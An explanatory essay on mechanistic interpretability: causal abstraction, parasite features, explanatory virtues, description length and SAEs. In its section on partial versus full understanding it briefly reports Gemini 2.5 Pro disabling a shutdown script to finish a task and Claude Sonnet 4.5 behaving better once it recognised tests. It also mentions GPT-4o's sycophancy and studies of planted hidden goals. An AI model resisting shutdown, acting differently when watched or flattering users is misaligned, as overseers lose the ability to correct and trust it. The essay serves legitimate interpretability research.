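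IIA is a different test because it counts right answers after swaps. A swap creates a new combination of coordinates, which the map can convert into activations that produce the right name. A model can therefore score 100% on swaps between different inputs while failing on the same sentences without a swap. Reporting the model's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA would reveal such cases, but it wouldn't reveal a trained model that gets the right answers by different steps, which is the case the theorem covers.

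### A hard case for intuition

The circuit with gates *D*₁ and *D*₂ from the previous section is a small example of this. *D*₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs and nothing depends on *D*₁, yet a translation turns the circuit into the three-gate algorithm.

For the input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so *D*₁ = 1 and *D*₂ = 0, and the output is "different". Setting *D*₁ to 0 leaves the output as "different". In the algorithm, setting *B*₁ to 0 changes the answer to "same", because neither pair now counts as matching. The translation defines *B*₂ as XNOR(*D*₁, *D*₂), which is 0 here, so setting *B*₁ to 0 while keeping *B*₂ at 0 means setting *D*₁ to 0 and *D*₂ to 1. The output then becomes "same", as it does in the algorithm, but only because the translation also sets *D*₂ to the new answer.

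Many people would say that this circuit doesn't run the three-gate algorithm. It is hard to defend that view by pointing to what the circuit represents, because Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that it meets their three conditions for representing the relation in the first pair. However, the representation is an operation on the circuit, which can include rewiring a gate, rather than a particular state of the gates.

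### When triviality does no harm

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the theorem could count as good news. They compare it to a 1970 result by Conant and Ashby, who argued that anything that regulates a system well must contain a model of it. People usually welcome such results because they let us infer something about a system's inside from its success. Similarly, the proof by Sutter and colleagues shows how to control any successful network through concepts such as "same shape", changing each concept without disturbing the others. If control is the only goal, it doesn't matter that another algorithm's concepts could work too.

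This defence works better in principle than in practice. Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that the necessary changes may be too complicated to compute or carry out. Also, anyone who follows the recipe must already know the algorithm's answer for every combination of values. They could get the same control by running the algorithm themselves and forcing the network to output the result. An explanation should do more, such as predict what the network will do on inputs nobody has tried.

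### Allowing only linear maps

The most common remedy is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. A rotation can't contain a large lookup table, and the restriction also rules out the translation of the *D*₁ and *D*₂ circuit, because XNOR is not linear. Another reason for the restriction is that if a linear map can extract some information from a layer, later parts of the network can probably extract it easily too.

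The main objection is that this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces. The recurrent networks that store a symbol's position in the size of a vector are a counterexample. Researchers who want to test the hypothesis with causal abstraction can't use a method that presupposes it. Neuroscientists similarly disagree about whether linear mappings between brain recordings and computational models are too permissive or too restrictive.

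Linear maps may also be too permissive for neural networks. Sutter and colleagues found that a linear map's IIA sometimes exceeded the language model's accuracy, which suggests that the map had partly learned the task.

### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, explain how a linear map can produce a false match. They begin with a language model that makes verbs agree with singular and plural subjects. Adding a neuron that records whether the subject is masculine or feminine doesn't change the model's outputs if the neuron isn't connected to anything later in the network. But an alignment map can combine this neuron with the direction that controls the verb, so that swapping "man" for "woman" changes "is" to "are".

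A parasite feature links a discriminative direction, which separates inputs by some property, to a steering direction, which changes the output when someone moves the activations along it. The two directions have no causal connection in ordinary runs.

The arithmetic shows why some linear maps allow this more easily than others. When a researcher swaps one coordinate, the base activation *h*ᵇ changes to

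*h*ᵇ + (*r* · (*h*ˢ − *h*ᵇ)) *w*

where *h*ˢ is the source activation, *r* is the direction along which the swap compares the two runs, and *w* is the direction in which it moves the base. In a rotation, *r* and *w* are the same. In other invertible linear maps they can differ, provided that *r* · *w* = 1.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones. The second is −2 in every test sentence, because all the subjects are singular. A value above 0 would make the verb plural. With *r* = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 3), swapping from a feminine source into a masculine base gives (−1, −2) + 2 × (1, 3) = (1, 4), so the verb becomes plural. A rotation raises the second coordinate most when it uses a direction halfway between the two axes, but this gives only (0, −1), so the verb stays singular. If the second coordinate had started at −0.5, the same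 rotation would have raised it to 0.5 and made the verb plural.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map can create a parasite feature whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart and each is tightly clustered. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In their experiments, a rotation followed by a linear transformation of just two coordinates was enough to make a subject's gender control whether Pythia-1B preferred singular or plural verbs. Rotations alone had a much less consistent effect.

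No researcher would seriously propose that gender controls verb number in English. The researchers' other main example is more worrying, because a public benchmark had proposed the variable as a real one. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might use a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, replacing that variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map produced the predicted changes with high accuracy.

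Further tests suggested that the match was false. Removing the two dimensions the map had found lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, although other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss. The researchers also trained maps to make the supposed carry variable change the answer by other amounts, from 1 to 9, and each worked at least 96.6% of the time. Success at changing the answer by 10 is therefore poor evidence that the model carries, since the same method also finds variables that would make the sums wrong.

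The model might still carry a one in some other way, perhaps using a non-linear representation. It is also not always clear when a match is parasitic, because Sutter, Yao and colleagues don't fully define what makes two directions causally independent. They offer two conditions, either of which should generally be enough: the properties are unrelated in the training data, or moving along one direction doesn't affect the output threshold on the other. Carrying and adding ten are related, so only the second condition can help.

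### Which changes of coordinates are safe

Whether a change of coordinates is linear also doesn't determine whether it preserves causal abstractions. Researchers often represent a concept with a block of several coordinates, and two networks may use different coordinates for the same concept. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove that every constructive abstraction built on a given set of blocks is preserved if researchers recode the values within each block in any one-to-one way and then rearrange the coordinates, as long as they keep track of which ones belong to which concept. Any other change breaks at least one abstraction.

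Their example of a harmful change is much like the translation of the *D*₁ and *D*₂ circuit. It replaces two binary variables, *x*₁ and *x*₂, with *y*₁, which is 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ and 0 if they match, and *y*₂, which equals *x*₂. Setting *x*₁ to 0 then means copying the current value of *y*₂ into *y*₁, so a simple intervention on one variable becomes an operation that involves both.

A non-linear change within a block is therefore safe, but a rotation that mixes two blocks may not be. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, rotating the inputs by 20 degrees spoiled the neuron-by-neuron alignment. However, the theorem by Zaghw and colleagues assumes that the original alignment is good. A parasite feature would survive all the permitted changes just as a real feature would.

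### Penalising complex maps

Another remedy is to allow non-linear maps but penalize complex ones. The Pythia results give this idea some support, because the maps needed for a perfect score became simpler as the model learned the task. A one-layer map that works is better evidence than an eight-layer map that would also have worked before training.

It is hard to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map. If a linear map scores 90% and a four-layer map scores 100%, the theory of causal abstraction doesn't determine which describes the network better. Researchers who used probes debated the same question, because a powerful probe can learn a property by itself instead of reading it from the network. They proposed ways to measure or limit a probe's complexity, but Sutter and colleagues say the debate was never settled. A penalty on complexity would also do little about the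 *D*₁ and *D*₂ circuit, because its translation needs only one extra gate.

### Requiring the alignment to generalise

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. Sutter and colleagues tested this on the sentences about two people by training the map on one set of names and evaluating it on another. IIA on the new names was low. This suggests that the map had learned facts about particular names rather than finding a general variable for their order.

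Alignments seem to predict a network's behavior on new inputs better when they pick out variables the network actually uses. The alignments that helped Huang and colleagues predict whether a language model would get unfamiliar versions of a task right were all linear. Geiger, Harding and Icard think such predictions work when the map picks out parts that the network uses to process the new inputs.

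Generalisation is a demanding test only if the new inputs differ enough from the training inputs. The perfect scores on untrained Pythia models came from sentences that the maps had not seen in training, but that contained familiar names. Failure can also be hard to interpret, because a network might use an algorithm for one range of inputs and something else outside it. Even a correct alignment would then fail on inputs outside that range.

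Some false alignments pass even when tested on new words. Sutter, Yao and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B sentences such as "The meal was excellent and pleasant" and asked for the sentiment, which depends on the adjectives. They trained a map to make the topic control the answer instead, with entertainment counting as positive and food as negative. On nouns and adjectives the map had never seen, swapping the topic multiplied the odds of the chosen label over the other by about 37. The map generalised because the model separates food from entertainment for those words too, even though it doesn't normally use that distinction to judge sentiment.

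## Criteria for preferring one explanation to another

A false alignment can pass even these tests, so researchers need reasons other than a high score to prefer one explanation to another. Philosophers of science call this the problem of theory choice. Ayonrinde and Jaburi combined four philosophical approaches to this problem in their Explanatory Virtues Framework, a method for ranking explanations that already meet the conditions for validity.

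An explanatory virtue is a property that gives reason to think an explanation is true. Explanatory values are the properties researchers look for in practice, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi want these to match the virtues. Their list draws on Bayesian probability theory, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch, and Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim, who in 1948 described scientific explanation as deduction from general laws.

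### Explaining observations separately and together

Under Bayes' rule, confidence in an explanation *E* depends on its prior, *P*(*E* | *B*), which is how probable it was given background theory *B*, and on its accuracy, *P*(*x* | *E*), which is how probable it made the data *x*. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, split the logarithm of accuracy into two parts:

log *P*(*x* | *E*) = Σᵢ log *P*(*x*ᵢ | *E*) + log [*P*(*x* | *E*) / Πᵢ *P*(*x*ᵢ | *E*)]

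The sum over single observations *x*ᵢ is descriptiveness, which measures how well the explanation predicts each observation on its own. The other term, co-explanation, measures how much better the explanation predicts the observations together than it would if they were unrelated.

Suppose researchers test a language model on two tasks and both tests come out positive. Under one explanation, both tasks use the same attention head, and there is a 50% chance that the head works as described. If it does, both tests will be positive, and if it doesn't, neither will. Each positive result therefore has a probability of 0.5, as does the pair. If the results were independent, both would be positive only a quarter of the time, so the co-explanation is log₂(0.5 / 0.25) = 1 bit. Under a rival explanation, each task uses a separate head, with an independent 50% chance for each. The pair then has a probability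 of 0.25, so the co-explanation is 0. If the two explanations had equal priors, the shared head is now twice as probable as the separate ones. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention induction heads as a real example, since models seem to reuse them for many tasks.

The split between co-explanation and descriptiveness depends on how researchers describe the data. If they record the first result and whether the second agrees with it, the shared-head explanation gives these observations probabilities of 0.5 and 1, and the pair still has a probability of 0.5. Co-explanation falls to 0 and descriptiveness rises by 1 bit, although the explanation has not changed.

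The formula also does not reward connections when an explanation predicts every output with certainty. A rule that correctly predicts every output with probability 1 has a co-explanation of log(1/1) = 0, and so does a list that gives each output separately. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that co-explanation requires observations that could have varied. This requirement is awkward for neural networks, because their computations are deterministic. Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that the full trace of a network lacks co-explanation because it treats every input separately. That is reasonable as a verbal judgement, but their formula would also assign zero to an algorithm that predicts every output perfectly.

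### Definite predictions

A precise explanation rules out a lot. "Dropped objects accelerate at about 9.8 metres per second squared" is more precise than "dropped objects fall". Ayonrinde and Jaburi define precision in words as the expected log-likelihood of the data if the explanation is true, but they write it as

Prec(*E*) = 𝔼_{*x*∼𝒳} [log *P*(*x* | *E*)]

where 𝒳 is the set of possible observations. This formula doesn't match the words. Wojtowicz and DeDeo, who introduced the measure, average over the data that the explanation itself predicts. The later formula averages over a set that is the same for every explanation.

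The difference between the two formulas can reverse the ranking of two explanations. Suppose a network answers "same" half of the time. One explanation always gives "same" a probability of 0.99, and another always gives it 0.5. By Wojtowicz and DeDeo's definition, the confident explanation scores −0.08 bits and the vague one −1 bit, so the confident explanation is more precise even though it is wrong. By the later formula, averaged over the network's actual answers, the confident explanation scores −3.33 bits and the vague one still scores −1 bit.

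If 𝒳 follows the real frequencies, the formula measures correctness, which accuracy already covers. If 𝒳 treats all outcomes as equally likely, the vaguest explanation always scores highest. Averaging over the explanation's own predictions, as the verbal definition requires, fixes both problems. Two other virtues, power (expected descriptiveness) and unification (expected co-explanation, which equals precision minus power), need the same correction.

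A more precise explanation is not always better. Wojtowicz and DeDeo point out that definite predictions are easier to test, but that an explanation with less definite predictions may be more sensible when the situation is uncertain. Some statisticians go further and recommend the least precise distribution that fits what they know.

### Consistency, fruitfulness and laws

Kuhn listed five criteria for choosing between theories: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scope corresponds to unification. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as inconsistent if a contradiction follows from it (*E* ⊨ ⊥). They measure simplicity in any of three ways: by the number of things an explanation refers to, by its description length, or by the length of the shortest program that could produce it.

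Fruitfulness is the probability *P*(*x*ᴵ | *E*) that an explanation *E* gives to data *x*ᴵ that nobody had when they devised it. Einstein's general relativity predicted how far the sun would bend starlight, and Arthur Eddington's observations during the 1919 eclipse agreed with his prediction. In machine learning terms, fruitfulness is performance on a test set, while accuracy is performance on the training data. The test set can also come from a different kind of data, as when Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on passages where two rules for choosing a name give different answers.

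Ayonrinde and Jaburi count usefulness on a practical task as a kind of fruitfulness, but the formula doesn't cover it. A direction in activation space can be useful for changing a model's behaviour without assigning a probability to any observation.

An explanation is lawful if it appeals to general laws or derives universal principles about neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this nomologicity. A law has to hold for a reason, so "all gases expand when heated under constant pressure" is a law, but "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald" is not, because it could be true only by coincidence. Their framework has no formula for lawfulness. They compare listing a model's features to naming beetles without learning how they evolved, and they hope that theories of how networks learn will eventually supply laws. But biologists, from whom the field took its idea of a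 mechanism, explain a great deal without universal laws, so lacking laws seems a less serious fault in an explanation than making a failed prediction.

### Explanations that are hard to vary

Deutsch argues that a good explanation must be hard to vary as well as falsifiable. In one Greek myth, winter comes because Persephone has to visit Hades every year and her mother Demeter grieves. The myth is falsifiable, and false, because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once. But its defenders could change the characters or their motives and keep the same predictions. The explanation based on the tilt of the Earth's axis doesn't allow such changes, because the same tilt that warms one hemisphere cools the other.

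Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if it is at a local maximum of

hv(*E*) = log Acc(*E*) − *k*(*E*)

where Acc(*E*) is accuracy and *k* is a measure of complexity. At a local maximum, no explanation that differs by only a few edits has a higher score.

The formula correctly penalises detail that doesn't affect an explanation's predictions. Deleting Demeter's grief shortens the myth without changing its predictions, so the score goes up. But repeated deletion eventually leaves only "It turns cold once a year", which explains nothing. This sentence may well be at a local maximum, because nothing more can be deleted and no small edit turns it into the theory of axial tilt.

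Adding detail to an explanation of a network could lower its score before raising it. Suppose the explanation "the model usually picks the right name" takes 40 bits to state and gives the data a log-probability of −100 bits. Subtracting the length from the log-probability gives a score of −140. A full account of the circuit might take 80 bits and raise the log-probability to −20, for a score of −100. The full account is better, but the first few words added to the short explanation may lengthen it without making the data more probable.

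Another difficulty is that replacing Persephone with another goddess leaves the myth's score unchanged. If the definition allows such ties, this substitution doesn't count against the myth, though it is exactly what Deutsch objected to. But forbidding ties would mean that almost nothing is hard to vary, because renaming a variable also produces a tie.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that a modification should make an explanation worse at predicting new data, after accounting for its complexity, but their formula uses accuracy on data already collected. Adding an exception that fits a few chance results could therefore raise an explanation's score. If greater complexity simply means a lower prior, hv is the ordinary Bayesian score, and only the comparison with nearby explanations is new.

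A second measure, based on work by the philosopher Samuel Schindler, applies to hypotheses added to rescue an explanation from awkward data. Such a hypothesis *H* is ad hoc if it makes the data more probable but is supported by neither the original explanation *E* nor background theory *B*. The measure is *P*(*H*) − *P*(*H* | *E*, *B*), and *H* counts as ad hoc only if the result is above zero. But a hypothesis can lack support without having anything against it. For example, someone might add "except in sentences about milk" to a rule about names. If nothing known about the network bears on milk, the two probabilities are equal and the result is zero, so the measure misses an obviously arbitrary exception. Counting zero as ad hoc would fix this.

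Asking what else an added hypothesis predicts is more informative than asking whether it looks like an excuse. For example, the hypothesis that other heads take over from the ablated Name Mover Heads predicted that those heads would contribute more after the ablation, which researchers could measure.

### Rating four methods

Ayonrinde and Jaburi used the framework to assess four methods: clustering, compact proofs, SAEs, and circuits justified by causal abstraction. Clustering sorts a network's inputs or activations into groups and uses a typical member of each group to predict behaviour. Compact proofs turn an explanation into a formal guarantee about a network's performance.

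| Method | Causal account | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering | Poor | Falsifiable; fewer clusters make it simpler | Low accuracy on complex models; may fail on outliers |
| SAEs | Partial | Accuracy; tests on new data | Easy to vary; no laws |
| Circuits | Good | Falsifiable; accurate under interventions | Little unification, co-explanation or lawfulness |
| Compact proofs | Good | Directly reward accuracy and simplicity | No known way to get useful guarantees for much larger models |

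Some researchers consider sparse autoencoders (SAEs) easy to vary because people using them often enlarge the list of features, or let more features be active at once, without a clear justification. Some features also have little effect on what the network does next, so they act as free parameters.

For circuits, researchers often check completeness and minimality as well as faithfulness. A circuit *C* is complete if removing the same components *K* from it and from the whole model *M* leaves the two with similar performance *F*, so that |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| is small. It is minimal if every component makes a difference in at least one such test. The three criteria can conflict, and a circuit scores no better on any of them for sharing parts with the circuit for another task.

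Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank simplicity, fruitfulness and hard-to-varyness as the most important virtues for choosing between valid explanations. They find that current methods neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and lawfulness, and consider compact proofs promising.

These ratings are judgements made with a three-grade rubric. Two raters could disagree about the phrases that separate the grades, such as "moderate emphasis". The ratings assess how far each method takes a virtue into account. They don't come from applying the formulas to particular explanations, so a researcher can't use them to decide which of two circuits to believe. The comparison is also uneven, because compact proofs only evaluate explanations that other methods have produced. Compact proofs were rated highest, and Jaburi has co-written research on them.

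### When virtues conflict

One explanation of a network may be more accurate and another simpler. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest looking for explanations on the Pareto frontier, where no rival is better on one virtue without being worse on another. This eliminates an explanation that is both longer and less accurate than a rival. But if one explanation is 100 bits long and predicts 95% of outputs, and another is 20 bits long and predicts 90%, both stay on the frontier.

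Wojtowicz and DeDeo show that Bayes' rule adds together descriptiveness, co-explanation and the logarithm of the prior, each with a weight of one. They suggest that conspiracy theorists give too little weight to the complexity of their theories. A conspiracy theory has high co-explanation because it connects many odd facts, but it needs an ever more elaborate cover-up to deal with contrary evidence.

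This rule only specifies how to combine the evidence with the prior, so researchers must still decide how much a simpler or more unified explanation should gain in the prior. Counting how many virtues an explanation has is worse, because some merits get counted more than once. Accuracy contains descriptiveness and co-explanation, and it appears again in the formula for hard-to-varyness. Researchers who want to rank explanations therefore need a further rule, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people with different goals may trade the virtues off differently.

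### Truth or convenience

Fruitfulness has the best claim to be a sign of truth, because people can't adjust an explanation to fit data they haven't seen. The case for simplicity is mixed. Anyone can improve a fit by adding exceptions, so preferring simplicity protects against explanations that merely memorise the data. But some of simplicity's appeal has little to do with truth. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note that people also like simple explanations because they seem elegant and are easier to remember, teach and use.

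People's preferences don't always follow the explanatory virtues. In one experiment, participants had to explain why a woman named Lois painted her nails in the shower. They tended to prefer "she is afraid of spilling nail polish on her antique rug" to "she is obsessive-compulsive", although the second explanation would unify the behaviour with many others.

The full trace suggests that some virtues are about something other than truth. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that it lacks simplicity, unification, fruitfulness, hard-to-varyness and lawfulness, yet every line of it is true of the network. They could fairly reply that virtues are only a guide when people are uncertain, and that nobody has to infer a trace because a computer can record it. But then the trace's flaw is that it isn't useful to a human reader. Simplicity can therefore make one explanation more probable and another merely easier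 to use, and a single simplicity score doesn't distinguish the two cases.

### Explanations for a purpose

If some virtues are about usefulness, it matters what people want to use an explanation for. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, defend explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists need several models of a system for different aims. They reject the idea that there is one correct way to decompose a network, and would judge decompositions by how well each supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose the more practical standard of how far an insight enables decisions and interventions outside interpretability research.

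Different purposes can favour different explanations of the same model. A short rule with a known error rate may be best for predicting ordinary behaviour. People who want to control a behaviour may need only one direction in activation space. Someone debugging a model wants to know where a particular error arises, even if the explanation covers nothing else. Someone who wants to understand the model needs an explanation simple enough to reason with.

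An explanation that serves one purpose may not serve another. For example, parasite features let researchers reliably control a model's answers but didn't help them understand how the model normally produced those answers.

### Short explanations of very large models

Some critics doubt that good mechanistic explanations of large models exist. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), AI models are complex systems, like the weather, whose behaviour comes from many weak interactions. Meteorologists study large-scale patterns rather than tracing every molecule, and the article recommends that AI researchers also start from higher-level patterns, such as representations spread over many neurons.

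The article's central argument compares the size of a model with the size of an explanation. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take less than a kilobyte. If such a short description captured the model's behaviour, people could presumably have built a much smaller model. The article adds that compression loses the rare cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often where the risks lie.

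The argument about size is convincing against a one-paragraph explanation of a whole model, but less so against an explanation of a single behaviour, which can be short even if a complete collection of such explanations would be enormous. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, and it also applies to the virtues. Suppose a model behaves differently on one input in 10,000. A test of 1,000 inputs would probably miss this, so an explanation that described the exception would be longer and no more accurate on the test. The formula for hard-to-varyness would therefore favour deleting the exception, even if it is the one that matters for safety.

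The AI Frontiers article also looked at the field's record and concluded that the returns had been "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly influenced a decision, barely changed when researchers randomised some of a network's layers. Another group spent months studying one circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, but the circuit worked less well when they slightly changed the format of the task.

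Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, disputes this kind of verdict. Analysing an image network helped Zeiler and Fergus find a better one in 2013, and the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for other language models. Potts answers the claim that faithful explanations must become uselessly complex by arguing that networks are closed, deterministic systems built by people, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to explain. This shows that experiments on networks are easier, but not that short explanations exist. Potts also concedes that in 2025 interpretability still had no clear success in safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions.

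Williams and colleagues reject the criticism that the field is reductionist. They argue that mechanisms exist at many levels and that none is more real than the others. On this view, the higher-level research that AI Frontiers recommends could also be mechanistic, provided it shows what each representation does. This resolves part of the disagreement, but a high-level mechanism can still leave out rare cases.

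### Partial or full understanding

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team said it would instead judge its research by results on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen to track progress towards a larger goal.

The team's main example came from Anthropic. Researchers there tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When they subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The researchers understood the model only partially, but well enough for this purpose.

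Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving SAEs, judging progress mostly by how accurately they reconstructed activations with a given number of features. The team later found it hard to interpret improvements on this measure. It learned more by testing a practical prediction that classifiers built on a few SAE features would work better on new kinds of data, and the prediction proved mostly false. The team therefore wants to judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by results on tasks rather than by approximation error.

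A proxy task can still aim at understanding. The task might be to discover a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model, or to predict which change to a prompt will stop a behaviour. In another case from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Their explanation isn't mechanistic by the usual definition, but it led to a risky prediction that came true.

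Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied a few days later with *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing one value at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger, which exposes wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know about. Gao also argues that people who know why a method works are more likely to know when it will stop working, which matters because future systems may differ greatly from present ones.

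As evidence of progress, Gao cites circuits that need only about half a dozen attention channels and neurons to explain behaviours roughly as complex as choosing between Mary and John. By comparison, Wang and colleagues' 26 heads have 64 channels each, or 1,664 in all. The newer circuits also passed a stricter test, in which researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over all kinds of training text, not just similar sentences. However, these circuits come from models trained to have few connections, so they don't yet show that ordinary models have equally simple explanations. Gao expects researchers can extend the method to existing models.

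A reader commenting on Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argued that people can't fully understand models, because models absorb more detail about the world than a person can hold in mind. Being certain of the answer to even one question about a model would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that could change the answer. Gao acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible and that every current method scores zero on the strongest available tests, but argues that the attempt is worthwhile because success would be so valuable.

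*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) objects that if understanding must compete with simpler methods on task scores, only research that improves the scores will survive. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had partly anticipated this objection. It agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity but argued that too many already did. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) attributes the dispute to the lack of an agreed end goal.

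Different goals seem to call for different standards. People who want to stop a behaviour they can already measure can compare methods by how well they stop it, and have little reason to seek a complete explanation. Those checking whether a model has a dangerous behaviour that nobody has yet seen can't make this comparison. They can practise on models in which other researchers have planted hidden goals, but they then need a reason to think that an undiscovered goal in a real model would show up in the same way.

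## Measuring how simple an explanation is

People who agree that an explanation should be simple may still disagree about which of two explanations is simpler. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the choice among their three measures (number of entities, description length and shortest program) as an open question for interpretability.

Addition modulo 113 is a convenient test case, and researchers have trained small networks to do it. The task is to add two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so 100 and 50 give 37. There are 113² = 12,769 possible inputs. If a network gets them all right, one explanation of its outputs is a lookup table of all the answers, and another is the rule "(a+b)%113", where % means "take the remainder".

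| Measure | Lookup table | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Number of entities | 1 table, or 12,769 entries | 3 (addition, remainder, 113) |
| Description length | About 87,000 bits | 72 bits |
| Shortest program | Slightly longer than the rule | About as long as the rule |

The number of entities in an explanation depends on what counts as an entity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out another weakness of this measure: a huge table and a single number count equally.

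Description length is the number of bits needed to write an explanation in a code chosen in advance. Specifying one of 113 possible answers takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.82 bits, so listing 12,769 answers in a standard order takes about 87,000 bits. The rule is nine characters long, so writing it takes 72 bits at 8 bits per character.

Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, hardly distinguishes the rule from the table, because a few extra characters of code can apply the rule to every input and print the whole table. No general procedure can compute this length, and it ignores how long the program takes to run. Even the full trace of a network's calculation would count as fairly simple, since a short program could regenerate it from the weights and the prompt. Work on compact proofs instead measures the computation needed to check a proof.

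### Paying for mistakes

Description length is also useful for comparing explanations that make mistakes. The minimum description length principle recommends the explanation *M* of the data *D* that minimises

*L*(*M*) + *L*(*D* | *M*)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the explanation, and the second is the number needed to correct its errors. Together they form a two-part code, from which a reader can recover the data exactly.

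Suppose a short rule for the network's answers is wrong on 1% of inputs, or about 128 of them. Each correction takes log₂ 12,769 ≈ 13.6 bits to identify the input and another 6.8 to give the right answer, so the corrections add roughly 2,600 bits to the length of the rule. If the rule takes 400 bits, the whole description takes about 3,000, which is less than 4% of the table's length. In this code, a short rule could be wrong on almost a third of inputs and still give a shorter description than the table.

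Under this code, adding an exception to the rule is worthwhile if it takes fewer than about 20.5 bits for each error it removes. The exact threshold depends on the code. A more efficient code that doesn't record the order of the corrections needs only about 1,900 bits for all 128 corrections, so comparisons are fair only if both explanations use the same code. The score also counts a dangerous error the same as a harmless one.

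The data so far are only the network's outputs, so the 72-bit rule scores equally well for every network that adds modulo 113 correctly. To compare explanations of how a network works, researchers have to describe something inside it.

### Scoring sparse autoencoders in bits

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, chose to describe activations. They imagine using an SAE to send a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits the list of feature directions once. Then, for each token, the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly. If *L* features out of *D* are active and each strength takes *B* bits, the cost per token is at most about

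*L* × (*B* + log₂ *D*)

One SAE for GPT-2 small has 25,000 features, of which about 65 are active at once. Identifying the active features and giving each one's strength in 7 bits takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for sending the 768 original activations at the same precision. This comparison somewhat favors the SAE, because the SAE captures only 93% of the variance and the total leaves out the bits needed to correct the rest. Ayonrinde and colleagues instead set a maximum error and look for the shortest description that stays within it.

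They also consider the opposite extreme, a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, and calculate its description length as 13,993 bits. They got that figure by multiplying the 7 bits by log₂ *D*, but the formula adds them. The correct result is about 2,000 bits, which is still more than for the SAE but less than for the original activations.

These figures leave out the bits needed to send the list of directions. This hardly matters for the SAE, because its list takes about 134 million bits, or 0.13 bits per token if the sender describes a billion tokens. But someone could also use a billion recorded activations as the list and refer to each by number, at only 30 bits per token, which would make the list a copy of the data. The score can rule out this kind of memorisation only if it includes the size of the list.

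A short description may still be unreadable, as a compressed file usually is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore require independent additivity, which means a reader can understand each feature separately and then add the explanations together. Without this property, the reader of an SAE with thousands of features would have to learn how millions of pairs of them interact.

They tested their approach on images of handwritten digits by training SAEs of different sizes to the same reconstruction error. SAEs with few features, many of them active at once, learned small fragments of digits. Those with many features and few active at once learned something close to whole digits from the training data. The SAE with the shortest description learned strokes that several digits share. The result is encouraging, but the researchers judged the features by eye and didn't test whether the shortest description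 of a language model's activations is also the most readable.

Their analysis of feature splitting shows more exactly how counting active features differs from counting bits. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of tokens. An SAE could add a third feature for tokens that have both, and use the original two only when they occur alone. This change always lowers the average number of active features, so it always looks better when judged by sparsity. But if the two features are independent, the number of bits needed to record which features are active rises from 0.938 to 0.954 per token. If they occur together on 8% of tokens, it falls to 0.685, so the third feature is worth adding by this measure too.

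Description length can also favour hierarchies of features. A code can record whether "animal" is active, and record whether "bird" is active only when "animal" is. This takes fewer bits than using separate features for birds and other animals, although more features are active on average.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi later wrote that replacing sparsity with description length had solved several problems with SAEs, including unwanted splitting and the choice of size. The digit experiment and the calculations support the weaker claim that description length gives a principled way to make these choices. Making them this way requires training and comparing many SAEs, and Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest building the measure into training instead.

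### Breaking up the weights

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) splits a network's weights into components that add up to the original network. It splits weights rather than activations because the weights do the computing and the activations are the results. The network should need only a few components on any one input. Each component should also be simple, meaning that it spans few layers and has low rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it uses.

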